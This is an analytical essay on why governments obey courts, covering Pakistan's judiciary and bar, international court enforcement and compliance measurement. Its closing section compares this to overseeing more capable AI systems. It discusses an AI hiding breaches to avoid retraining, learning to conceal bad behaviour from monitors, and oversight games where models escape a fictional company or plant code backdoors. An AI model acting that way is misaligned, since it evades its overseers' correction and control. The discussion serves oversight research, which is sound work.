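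The bar is also divided, as it nearly was in 2007. Factions friendly to Musharraf had controlled the Supreme Court Bar Association for two years before Muneer Malik took over. He won only weeks before Chaudhry's suspension, after a disputed count and a second vote. If his opponent had won, there might have been no telephone calls and no strike. In the association's election soon after the 26th Amendment, a group supposedly backed by the government won, according to Dawn's *Disunited legal community* (2024). In July 2026 Ali Ahmad Kurd, one of the leaders of 2007, began a new campaign with about two dozen bar officials, but the two main national bar bodies did not support it, according to The Express Tribune's *Bracing for a new movement* (2026).

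Lawyers who do protest face more risk. Dawn's *Hostage by law* (2025) describes many cases against lawyers who work on subjects the state wants kept quiet, and says other lawyers have helped bring those cases.

A constitutional amendment may also be harder to march against than a general who has locked up judges. In The Express Tribune's *ICJ report deplores judicial independence in Pakistan after 26th, 27th Constitutional Amendments* (2026), the International Commission of Jurists contrasts Musharraf's open dismissals with changes that parliament made by vote. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because lawyers had a removed judge to rally around when Tariq Mehmood Jahangiri lost his seat on the Islamabad High Court in December 2025, yet managed only a partial strike, according to Daily Times' *Lawyers split as partial strike follows IHC judge's removal* (2025).

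Challenging the government through the courts has also become harder. In 2007 Ahsan could take his case to the Supreme Court and gradually win over its judges. In August 2026 the Supreme Court refused even to accept a petition against the 27th Amendment, Express News reported. Ordinary court orders may also be losing force. That month eight members of the Pakistan Bar Council, which regulates the profession, accused the government of deliberately defying a Supreme Court order to move Imran Khan to a hospital, according to The Express Tribune's *Govt faces lawyers' ire over Imran hospital order* (2026).

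The government says it has the legal profession's support. In November 2026 the Pakistan Bar Council held a ceremony for the new court's first anniversary, which only two Supreme Court judges attended. A council member said the court had decided 8,700 cases. Tarar told the audience that lawyers had endorsed the court in the latest Supreme Court Bar Association election, as Hasnaat Malik (2026) reported in *Law minister defends creation of FCC*.

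The most promising sign for the amendments' opponents has come from inside the coalition. Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, who now leads the PPP and had strongly supported the new court, said in November that a "brute majority" had pushed the 27th Amendment through. He asked whether a court could work if only the government trusted it. *Bilawal's speech raises more questions about FCC* (Malik, 2026) quotes a member of the bar council, Salahuddin Ahmed, who compared the PPP's earlier support to feeding a crocodile in the hope that it "eats you last". The insurance account predicts that a party will change its mind in this way when it begins to fear its partners, but the change can help the judges only if the PPP acts on it, as Sharif did in 2009.

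## Why do states obey international courts?

Pakistan's judges could call on lawyers, voters and eventually a large political party for support. An international court rarely has such allies in the country it rules against, and it has no police. If a government disobeys, the court needs others to impose consequences, such as trading partners, other governments or the country's own judges.

### Permission to retaliate

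The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a government that wins a case punish the loser. A panel of experts hears the complaint, and the losing government gets a reasonable time to change its policy. If it doesn't, the winner may ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators cap the retaliation at roughly the amount of trade the winner loses because of the illegal policy.

Retaliatory tariffs work by turning the losing state's exporters against the policy. In 2003, after President George W. Bush lost a WTO case over his steel tariffs, the EU threatened to tax American goods, including Florida oranges. Bush needed Florida in the 2004 election, and he dropped the steel tariffs in December 2003. In March 2004 the EU began raising tariffs over an illegal American tax break for exporters, with WTO permission to tax goods worth $4 billion a year. Congress repealed the tax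 break that October.

A rich government can lose a case and keep its policy if it is willing to accept trade retaliation. The EU did this with its ban on hormone-treated beef, while the United States retaliated against about $117 million of European trade a year. A small country may be unable to retaliate enough to matter. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua and Barbuda retaliate for $21 million a year over American restrictions on online gambling. That sum would have been trivial for the United States, and tariffs on American goods would have raised prices for Antiguans.

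### Fines and withheld money

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a member state to the EU Court of Justice. If the government ignores the judgment, the Commission can return and ask for a fine. It can ask at the first hearing if the government never reported the national laws needed to carry out an EU directive. The European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024) explains how the Commission calculates a daily penalty:

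flat rate × seriousness (1 to 20) × duration (1 to 3) × the country's ability to pay

In 2017 Belgium was 18 months late in passing most of its rules on high-speed internet networks. The European Commission asked the EU Court of Justice to fine it about €54,600 a day. Belgium then passed more of the missing rules, and the Commission cut its request to about €6,000 a day. In July 2019 the Court set the penalty at €5,000 a day, and Belgium complied fully 106 days later.

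By the end of 2023 the Court of Justice had imposed sanctions in 47 cases. Governments had complied in 31 of them, on average 1.3 years after the sanction. In the other 16 they were still breaking EU law and had paid about €1.4 billion, more than five times as much as in all the closed cases. Italy alone had paid €262 million over illegal landfill sites. The Commission rightly points out that such problems can take years to fix, but a government that can pay in instalments may also find delay easier than reform.

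The Commission settles 96.6 percent of its cases before it proposes any sanction. This is weaker evidence that governments fear fines than it seems, because about two-thirds of the cases begin when a government misses a deadline for reporting new laws.

The EU can collect a fine without the government's help by deducting it from money it would otherwise send. It did this when Poland refused to pay a fine of €1 million a day over a disciplinary body for judges. It can also hold back much larger sums. It blocked €6.3 billion for Hungary over corruption, according to Belga News Agency's *European Court of Auditors sees shortcomings in protection of EU financial interests*.

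Even sums like that may not move a government whose power depends on the policy. The European Implementation Network's *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied*, a report by groups that campaign for governments to carry out court judgments, says that illiberal governments such as Hungary's weighed what they would gain and lose, and often answered demands for independent courts with superficial changes. The Commission also bargains. In December 2023 it released about €10 billion in other funds to Hungary, just before EU leaders needed Viktor Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine.

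### Governments that check each other

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 members of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. The court can award compensation, but other governments check whether the state obeys. The losing government has six months to submit a plan for complying. A committee of foreign ministers or their deputies then questions the government, sometimes for years, until the committee agrees to close the case. If the government refuses to comply, two-thirds of the committee can send the case back to the court. As a last resort, the members can expel the state.

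This works best on governments that want the respect of other governments. In 2023 the court ruled against Lithuania for restricting a children's book that showed same-sex couples. Within two years Lithuania had changed its law and done everything else the judgment required.

The system has much less influence over governments that don't mind criticism. The Strasbourg court told Turkey in 2019 to release Osman Kavala, a businessman and activist. The ministers' committee discussed his case at every meeting in 2025, and at the end of the year he was still in prison, according to the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026). Azerbaijan stopped answering the committee in March 2025. In 2022 the other members used their strongest penalty and expelled Russia for invading Ukraine, which removed their remaining influence over it. Russia ignores the committee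 completely and owes more than €3 billion in compensation.

### Judges at home

A government finds a ruling harder to ignore once its own judges have adopted it. In the EU, a national judge who is unsure what EU law means can ask the Court of Justice, then use the answer to decide the case. The order that binds the government therefore comes from a domestic court and carries the usual penalties for disobeying it. As in American courts, the people who sue also do much of the monitoring of the government.

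National judges can also stop a state from complying with an international ruling. Webb gives an example in *Patience and Perseverance* involving the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. In 2012 it held that Italian courts had wrongly let victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany. Italy's parliament tried to bar such lawsuits, but in 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court refused to apply the ruling because it would have left the victims with no remedy.

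In 2004 the World Court told the United States to reconsider the convictions of Mexican prisoners who had not been informed of their right to consular help. President Bush ordered state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that he lacked the authority to do so, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín.

*Courts Resisting Courts* finds that national courts in Latin America have been worse than any other branch of government at carrying out the orders of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Independent judges may help an international court constrain their government, but they may also resist its orders to protect their own authority.

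### How often states comply

Published rates of compliance vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) collects earlier estimates for the World Court by Colter Paulson and Matei Alexianu. Webb sorts the court's final judgments from roughly 2013 to 2023. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers both the World Court and its predecessor.

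| Court and rulings | Source | What counts as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, all cases | Council of Europe | The ministers' committee closes the case | 949 closed in 2025; 3,889 pending at the end of the year, plus 3,025 against Russia |
| European Court of Human Rights, important judgments against EU states, past ten years | European Implementation Network | The same | 45.7% still pending in January 2025 |
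| EU Court of Justice, 382 rule-of-law rulings, 2019–25 | European Implementation Network | Researchers judge that the state has fully carried out the ruling, beyond the original case where necessary | 223 full, 98 partial, 35 none, 26 unclear |
| World Court, final judgments, 1946–2004 | Garay and colleagues, citing Paulson | Accepting the judgment as final and carrying it out reasonably and in good faith | 80% full up to 1987, then 60% |
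| World Court, final judgments, about 2013–23 | Webb | Paulson's definition | 5 full, 4 partial, 4 none, 5 that required nothing |
| World Court, interim orders | Garay and colleagues, citing Alexianu | Compliance with the order | About 50%, and falling |
| World Court and predecessor, land, river and sea disputes | *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* | The states carry out the ruling | 28 of 29, three of them after an appeal |

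Compliance looks much better for the border rulings than for Webb's sample, and time probably explains part of the difference. El Salvador and Honduras took 14 years to finish marking the border that the judges drew in 1992, so a researcher who checked after five years would have recorded a failure. Border rulings also often give each side something, and both gain from ending the dispute. Interim orders have the worst record because many require a government to change course during a conflict. In March 2022 the World Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused within days.

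The Strasbourg total does not distinguish formal from substantive compliance. Only 194 of the 949 cases closed in 2025 were "leading" cases, which reveal a new problem and often require wider reform. In most of the others, the government had compensated or otherwise helped the person who complained, but the underlying problem might remain. At the end of the year, 526 of the 1,162 leading cases against current members had been open for more than five years. A pending case does not always mean that the government has refused to comply, since some governments are well into their reforms.

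The EU court's 58 percent rate of full compliance is probably lower than its usual rate, because the researchers chose rulings on subjects such as judicial independence and media freedom, where governments have most reason to resist. In many cases of partial compliance, the judge who had referred the question to the court applied its answer, but parliament left the law unchanged. This resembles the American Social Security Administration's nonacquiescence.

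### Do EU judges give way to governments?

The record of compliance would also look better if judges avoided rulings that governments would reject. In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) looked for such avoidance in the EU Court of Justice's answers to 3,176 legal questions between 1987 and 1997. Any EU government may send the court its opinion on a case, even one that doesn't involve it. Carrubba and colleagues used these opinions to measure what governments wanted, giving more weight to governments with more votes in EU lawmaking.

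The court was more likely to rule for a litigant that had more support from governments. Carrubba and colleagues concluded that the judges were afraid governments would jointly change the law to reverse a ruling, or that a single government would ignore it and the others would let it.

Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *How the European Legal System Works*, rejected this after analysing the same data. They argued that the threat to reverse rulings was not credible, because governments can change an EU treaty only unanimously and any government that likes a ruling can block the change. They also argued that disobedience strengthens the court by producing new lawsuits, which give it more chances to rule.

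A dispute over pensions supports both sides. In 1990 the court ruled that company pension schemes must treat men and women equally. Governments feared enormous backdated claims and added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty to limit them. The judges adopted the governments' limit in 1993, shortly before the treaty took effect. A year later they ruled that the protocol did not cover the right to join a scheme, and they continued to expand equal treatment in that area.

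Stone Sweet and Brunell argue persuasively that governments rarely manage to reverse the court. But reversals may be rare because judges take the threat seriously and avoid provoking it, so their rarity does not prove that judges ignore the threat. The correlation that Carrubba and colleagues found shows that judges often agree with governments, but it does not prove that they do so out of fear. Governments may support the side with the better legal argument, or persuade the judges with a good argument of their own.

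### Are independent tribunals better?

Eric Posner and John Yoo argued in 2005 that states do better with dependent tribunals, such as arbitrators the two sides choose for a single dispute. Arbitrators who want more work have a reason to find an answer both sides can accept. Permanent judges with guaranteed terms can follow their own ideals or favour other countries' interests, so states will ignore them or stop using them. Posner and Yoo treated Europe's successful courts as exceptions that depended on its unusual political unity.

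In a reply the same year, Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that independent judges make states' promises believable. When many states sign a treaty, each wants to know that the others will keep it, and judges who depend on the parties to a dispute cannot reassure the other states. They also objected that compliance rates are a poor way to compare tribunals that hear very different cases. In their view, states give judges independence but keep some control through appointments, budgets and the power to rewrite treaties.

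Tribunals under the UN's law of the sea treaty show how hard the comparison is. Webb counts 15 final decisions, and states seem to have obeyed all but one. That appears to support Posner and Yoo's argument, because the treaty lets states choose between permanent courts and arbitration. But many of the disputes were technical, and the exception came from arbitration, when China in 2016 rejected an award in favour of the Philippines over the South China Sea.

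The WTO's Appellate Body is a better test. Before 1995 a government that lost a trade case could block the ruling. The WTO system that began that year made the adoption of rulings almost automatic and added seven standing judges to hear appeals. The United States objected that the judges treated their own past decisions as binding, and it blocked new appointments. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal.

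A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the appeal, which leaves the winner without permission to retaliate. Indonesia appealed this way in 2022 over its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did so in 2023 over its steel tariffs.

Posner and Yoo were right that a powerful state might turn against judges it could not control. Yet many governments still want independent judges. The WTO's Appellate Body heard appeals for more than two decades, and the EU, China, Japan and others have since agreed to use a substitute among themselves. The United States used one of the controls that Helfer and Slaughter describe, but did so to shut the Appellate Body down.

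### When nobody makes them pay

The Appellate Body failed because one member could disable the whole system. Nicaragua had faced the same problem at the United Nations. In the 1980s the United States armed rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government and mined the country's harbours. Nicaragua sued at the World Court. The Reagan administration withdrew from the case, and in June 1986 the court ordered the United States to stop and pay compensation. Nicaragua took the judgment to the UN Security Council, which has the power to enforce it, but the United States vetoed the resolution. Congress approved another $100 million for the rebels that year. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to the United States, dropped the compensation claim.

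According to Garay and colleagues, the Security Council has never enforced a World Court judgment. They propose letting any state retaliate against a government that disobeys one. That would help if many states acted together, but few would have retaliated against the United States for Nicaragua's sake.

The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, depends on its member states to arrest suspects who enter their territory, and several have declined. Mongolia, which relies on Russia for most of its fuel, welcomed Vladimir Putin in September 2024, and Tajikistan did so a year later. In January 2025 Italy arrested a Libyan police commander, Osama Elmasry Njeem, then released him on a technicality and flew him home. Hungary received Benjamin Netanyahu that April and announced that it was leaving the court. The judges found that Mongolia, Hungary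 and Italy had broken their obligations, but they can only report a government to the other members, who have no agreed penalty.

The International Criminal Court had more success in March 2025, when police in the Philippines arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and put him on a plane to The Hague. The Philippines had left the court six years earlier, but Duterte's family had fallen out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. In 2023, Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa after an opposition party asked a South African court to order his arrest.

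International courts therefore still depend on force and money, but they rely on others to supply them, and those others have their own reasons to help. Exporters want tariffs lifted, national judges want the government to obey their orders, and Marcos had little reason to protect a rival. This help fails when the offender is too strong to punish or no longer wants anything the others can withhold. It also fails when helping the court would hurt a government more than letting the offender go, as Mongolia seems to have decided when Putin visited.

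## Does a high rate of compliance show that a court is strong?

Researchers usually calculate compliance rates by checking what the government did after a court ruled. These rates leave out every unlawful act that never led to a ruling.

Suppose people bring 40 unlawful government acts to a court. In 15 cases the judges expect defiance, so they find a reason not to decide. They rule against the government in the other 25, and it obeys 24 times. The compliance rate is 96 percent, but the court has stopped only 24 of the 40 unlawful acts, or 60 percent. If a bolder court rules against all 40 and the government obeys 30 times, its compliance rate is 75 percent, but it has stopped six more unlawful acts.

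Epstein and Knight note that, in strict versions of the strategic theory of judging, judges foresee every reaction and never provoke an attack. Real judges sometimes misjudge how governments will react, but a 96 percent compliance rate may still mostly reflect how well they predict and avoid defiance.

### How cases drop out of the count

Even 60 percent is too high if some unlawful acts never reach the court and obeying some orders changes little. Suppose there were another 20 unlawful acts that nobody challenged. Suppose also that six of the 24 orders were too narrow to stop the unlawful conduct, and that in four other cases the government obeyed the order's words but continued the same conduct under a different rule.

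| What counts as success | Acts stopped | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government obeyed the ruling | 24 | 25 rulings | 96% |
| The same, counting every challenged act | 24 | 40 | 60% |
| The same, counting acts nobody challenged | 24 | 60 | 40% |
| Leaving out orders that were too narrow | 18 | 60 | 30% |
| Leaving out obedience in form only | 14 | 60 | 23% |

Most disputes never reach a judge. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, which compares published and unpublished job discrimination cases, warns that appeals may be a tiny and unrepresentative share of all disputes. People who expect a court to avoid their case also have less reason to bring it, so a timid court may have few awkward cases to turn away.

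Kastellec and Lax (2008), in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, tested how badly researchers can be misled by studying only the cases a court chooses to hear. They simulated a Supreme Court whose real views they had set, let it choose its cases in various ways, and checked what an observer would conclude from the cases it heard. The errors ranged from moderate to severe. They also re-examined a 2003 study in which David Klein and Robert Hume predicted how the Supreme Court would decide appeals about police searches and found that lower courts departed from those predictions 21 percent of the time. In 42 percent of those departures, the lower judges had apparently disobeyed the Supreme Court to reach a result that went against their own political leanings, which judges have little reason to do. Kastellec and Lax think the predictions were wrong because they were based on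 the unusual cases that the Supreme Court chooses to hear.

Courts that control their own docket can avoid a conflict with the government by declining a case. The US Supreme Court typically receives more than 8,000 petitions a year and hears fewer than 100. When it declines one, it issues no new order that the government could disobey. Judges can also take a case but avoid giving an order, as Marshall did in *Marbury*.

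Compliance also depends on how an order is worded. In *Rational Remedies*, Staton and Romero (2019) tested Staton and Vanberg's argument about vague rulings using the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which publishes reports on whether states carry out its orders. States complied more often with clear orders, and the court was vaguer when it wanted a policy change that required knowledge it might lack. A court could therefore improve its record by ordering only simple things, such as a fixed payment to a victim. Staton and Romero conclude that a poor record is not clear evidence of a weak court, since the judges may have taken on harder problems.

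Researchers must also decide what counts as compliance. Diana Kapiszewski and Matthew Taylor require "full execution of the action" that a court ordered, or complete avoidance of what it banned, and Staton and Romero adopt their definition. Partial compliance fails this test, but a government can pass it and still keep its policy, as the Social Security Administration did. Spriggs (1997), in *Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with supreme court opinions*, found that American agencies generally comply with the Supreme Court but sometimes respond in self-interested ways. Legal scholars use a separate term, effectiveness, for how far a rule changes behaviour as intended.

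In *Compliance*, Kapiszewski and Taylor (2012) propose one framework for measuring compliance and another for explaining it. Separating the two is sensible because a researcher who already thinks a government respects its courts may count a borderline response as compliance. Kapiszewski and Taylor also point out that compliance affects how judges decide later cases. If a government ignores several rulings and the judges respond by demanding less of it, the compliance rate will recover while the court grows weaker.

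### Treaties that ask for little

Scholars of international law had a similar argument in the 1990s. A group known as the managerial school, which included Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, observed that states mostly kept their treaties although hardly anyone punished violations, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. They thought states usually broke treaties because the wording was ambiguous, they lacked the means to comply, or circumstances had changed beyond their control, so they recommended advice, money and better information.

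Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, that a good record may mean only that a state's treaties require little, since states choose what they sign. They illustrated this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member whose district has cut rehearsals finds that its orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that kept rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Compliance rates leave out what the paper calls the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

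They used a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. Each would gain by cheating while the other kept its tariffs low, and as the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each country needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A world with little enforcement could therefore have excellent compliance, but only with shallow treaties.

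Some important treaties fit this argument. The SALT II arms agreement let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. States made most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-damaging chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. In trade and European integration, by contrast, states strengthened enforcement as they made deeper commitments.

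The START treaty is harder to explain, because it cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40 percent and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements need little enforcement, but they doubt that START was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its weapons anyway. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, which makes their theory hard to test.

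Staton and Romero think the argument fits human rights treaties less well. Compliance with these treaties varies widely, which suggests that many governments sign without intending to comply.

The comparison with courts is also imperfect, because a government can choose its treaties but not the rulings against it. The argument applies to courts only if judges choose rulings that are easy to obey, as Carrubba and Gabel think international judges do when they follow the wishes of other member governments.

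### When a strong court looks idle

Compliance rates can also make a court look weaker than it is. A government that expects to lose may drop an unlawful plan before anyone sues. *Rethinking Supreme Court power in the study of judicial impact* (2021) argues that scholars often underestimate courts' impact because they measure only their direct power over others.

Suppose the governments of two countries each consider 100 unlawful plans. Each government cares little about 60 of them and will obey any ruling against those. It badly wants the other 40 and will obey only half the rulings against them. In the first country, ministers fear the court and drop the 60 plans without trying them. The judges rule against the other 40, and the government obeys 20 times, a compliance rate of 50 percent. In the second country, ministers try all 100 plans. The judges rule against all of them, and the government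 obeys 80 times, a rate of 80 percent. Both courts have stopped 80 plans, but the first looks much weaker because ministers had already dropped the plans they would have given up easily. The first court has also done more good, since nobody had to live under those 60 plans while waiting for a ruling.

A government may also pass a law that it wants judges to strike down. *Judicial Review and Democratic Failure* (Fox and Stephenson, 2010) models a leader who must choose between a normal policy and a bold one. A competent leader knows which one the country needs, while an incompetent leader knows only that the normal policy is more likely to be right. Voters cannot tell which kind of leader they have and may take boldness as a sign of competence.

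Suppose the normal policy is right 70 percent of the time, and the leader values being right and re-election at 1 each. An incompetent leader who chooses the bold policy gives up 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in expected policy benefits. If the bold policy raises the chance of re-election by 15 percentage points, worth 0.15, the leader will choose the normal policy. But if a court is certain to strike down the bold policy before it takes effect, the leader loses no policy benefits by proposing it, and so proposes it. Fox and Stephenson call this the "bailout effect".

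A leader in that position will gladly obey the ruling. The case adds a struck-down law and an act of compliance to the court's record, although the court has only stopped something its own presence encouraged. Judges can also discourage such posturing, because voters learn from their rulings, as in Stephenson's earlier model. The bailout is smaller if the law takes effect before the court rules. In the example, a ruling halfway through the policy's life would leave the leader with a loss of 0.2, which is more than the benefit of boldness. Ward and Gabel, in *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*, add this delay to the model and find that later review never produces more posturing than earlier review, and often produces less.

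### Searching for hidden retreats

To find out how often judges hold back, political scientists have checked whether the US Supreme Court behaves differently when Congress is hostile. In *Separation-of-Powers Games in the Positive Theory of Congress and Courts* (1997), Segal studied the justices' votes in cases about the meaning of federal statutes between 1947 and 1992. Congress can reverse such a ruling by passing an ordinary law, so a justice who wants the ruling to last has a reason to make it acceptable to Congress. Segal found some evidence that justices did this, but most of his tests suggested they did not. He concluded that they overwhelmingly voted for the policies they preferred.

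Anna Harvey and Barry Friedman reached a different result in 2006. They followed more than 3,700 federal laws enacted between 1987 and 2001 to see which the Court struck down as unconstitutional. The conservative justices struck down more of them after Republicans won Congress in 1994. The estimated probability that the Court would strike down a law rose from about 4 in 10,000 when Congress constrained the justices to about 14 in 10,000 when it did not. This is a large relative increase, but it rests on only 22 struck-down laws. Republicans also took control of Congress only once in that period, so other changes in the mid-1990s could account for some of the difference.

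The two results may not conflict. Segal looked only at cases the Court had agreed to hear, whereas Harvey and Friedman started with every law, including those the Court never reviewed. In a later study, *Ducking trouble* (2009), they found that the Court was also less likely to hear challenges to federal laws when Congress constrained it. If justices avoid cases that could provoke Congress, they can vote freely in the ones they accept, and Segal's method would miss Congress's influence.

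Hall and Ura (2015), in *Judicial Majoritarianism*, found evidence that the US Supreme Court avoids hearing challenges to laws with strong support in Congress. They examined 260 important federal laws passed from 1949 to 2008. The Court considered 122 challenges to these laws and struck down all or part of a law 51 times. In the year after a law passed, the Court had about a 9 percent chance of hearing a challenge if the law had the least support in Congress, and 3 percent if it had the most. Once the Court took a case, support in Congress had no significant effect on whether it struck the law down. Support affected which challenges the Court heard only when the justices were ideologically distant from Congress, which suggests that they were avoiding conflict rather than simply agreeing with the laws.

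However, lawyers or lower courts may have retreated before the justices had to. Hall and Ura assumed that somebody would always bring a suitable case if the justices wanted one. Ryan Owens studied 542 petitions about federal statutes that the justices had singled out for discussion and found no sign of influence from Congress or the president. Some avoidance probably occurs before the Court rules, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from the justices.

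### Data that would show a court's real effect

To measure what a court achieves, researchers would need to know what the government would have done without it. They could start with a list of government acts and have lawyers judge which were unlawful, without telling them which had reached a court. They would then check whether each unlawful practice stopped, and whether officials obeyed any court order against it. The American counts of broken orders since 2025, even if complete, cannot provide this because they leave out unlawful acts that never led to an order.

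Many American courts assign judges to cases at random, which can help with the comparison. Judges with different backgrounds tend to rule differently, so the direction of a precedent depends partly on chance. *Judicial compliance in district courts* used this to measure how higher courts influence lower ones. It examined cases filed before a higher court's decision and resolved by lower courts after it, so nobody could have chosen whether to sue in response to the decision. Lower courts became 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule the same way as the higher court.

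Researchers could use the same method on governments. They could compare policies that happened to be challenged before a sceptical judge with similar policies challenged before a deferential one, then track what officials did over the next few years. Any lasting difference would be an effect of the judges, and it would already reflect any orders that officials ignored or evaded.

Random assignment cannot reveal the plans that ministers dropped before anyone sued. Researchers might learn about those by comparing what officials did before and after a court gained or lost jurisdiction, but politicians often change their own plans at the same time as they change a court's powers. Cabinet papers and government lawyers' advice would be better evidence, since they could show that ministers gave up a policy they wanted because they expected to lose in court.

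## Would the same forces restrain AI systems more capable than their overseers?

Courts often have to check people who know far more than they do. In 1984, while the US Supreme Court was considering a technical air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to manage new technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts and legislatures to understand. American law has coped by making agencies keep records and give reasons, so judges can check how an agency reached a decision without redoing the science.

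People overseeing an AI system more capable than themselves would be in a similar position to a court reviewing an expert agency. But the agency's staff can lose their jobs and care what their colleagues think, and an AI system may not be subject to either pressure.

### Who has made the comparison

Few authors have argued that the forces that lead governments to obey courts would also restrain AI. Most legal writing on the subject makes a different comparison.

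In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2022) argues that courts should review decisions that governments and companies make with AI. American judges have long looked harder at laws that burden minorities, because a majority may ignore minorities in ordinary politics. Katyal thinks AI systems create a similar risk when their training data leaves minorities out. One of her examples is a disabled woman in West Virginia whose yearly care funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. A court ruled for her because the contractor could not say what standards the algorithm applied. The judges could insist on reasons without understanding the algorithm, but they were giving orders to people, who then had to change what the software did.

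*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares the AI model to a judge. Judges and models both apply general rules to cases that nobody foresaw, so Caputo thinks legal theory can help with alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He asks how to bind a powerful decision-maker to rules, but his answers concern how it should interpret them. Understanding a rule doesn't ensure obedience, since a government can understand a ruling perfectly and still ignore it.

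Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues come closest to explaining obedience in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, run offices and fight. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work that states need from citizens, Kulveit and colleagues expect governments would lose much of their reason to care what people want. They do not apply this argument to judicial review, but it bears directly on courts, whose rulings also depend on people the government cannot do without.

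### Someone able to punish

Governments often obey courts because others, such as voters or a legislature, can punish them for refusing. An AI system faces this threat mainly from its developer, which can shut it down or retrain it until it behaves differently. Retraining can also change the system's preferences, a power that courts have never had over presidents.

However, punishment deters only those who have something to lose. Officials fear disgrace, but nobody knows whether an AI system would treat retraining as a loss. If it did, it would also have a reason to hide its breaches. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whom Caputo cites, propose giving AI models some private-law rights to encourage them to cooperate with people. These rights would give the models a stake in the legal order, though property and contracts could also give them the means to resist it.

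Public authorities can punish the developer instead. The best-known law for this is the European Union's AI Act, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that it is poorly suited to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Act assumes that a product's risks stay fairly stable once it is on sale, whereas an agent can keep changing what it does. The Act also splits enforcement between national authorities and an EU office, and governments struggle to pay for the expertise that either would need. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

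Even a well-funded regulator would rely on the company to control its model. The company might obey the regulator for the same reasons that governments obey courts, but its obedience would not help if it had lost control of the model.

### Breaches that overseers can see

In Vanberg's model, a government evades a ruling when voters are unlikely to notice. AI agents seem easier to watch than ministries, because a computer can record everything they do. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, and the extra work uses about 20 percent of the computing power involved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring covers all training and testing in which its stronger models can use tools, which is closer scrutiny than any court has the resources to give a government.

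A complete record helps only if the overseer can understand it in time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that oversight is hardest when a task is easy to do but hard to verify, and that agents act too fast for the people legally responsible for them. Developers can use other AI systems as monitors, but those monitors may fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) accept that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability widens. They still plan to use AI for oversight, because people alone could not keep up. They also warn that if developers train a system on what its monitor catches, the system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

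In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as this gap grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape or deceive and the other tries to stop it. They rated each model's general ability on a scale like chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. They worked out how fast each side's skill at a game rises with general ability, and used this to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

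| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The Debate result is much worse than it looks, because a judge flipping a coin would be right half the time, whereas an overseer acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

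These estimates already assume that the overseer can get help. Engels and colleagues let a trusted model check a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. This can work better than checking a much stronger system in one step, but every check has to succeed. Three independent checks that each work 90 percent of the time all succeed only 73 percent of the time.

The figures are rough because Engels and colleagues told the models to play the villain, which is different from a system pursuing its own aims, and extended trend lines from models that existed by early 2025. Their finding that the type of contest matters will probably hold up better. In Debate and Wargames, extra ability helped the overseers but gave their opponents little advantage. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers more than the overseers. An overseer should therefore choose contests that favour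 it. Judges do something similar when they rule on whether an official had the legal power to act, a question they know how to answer, and leave aside whether the policy was wise.

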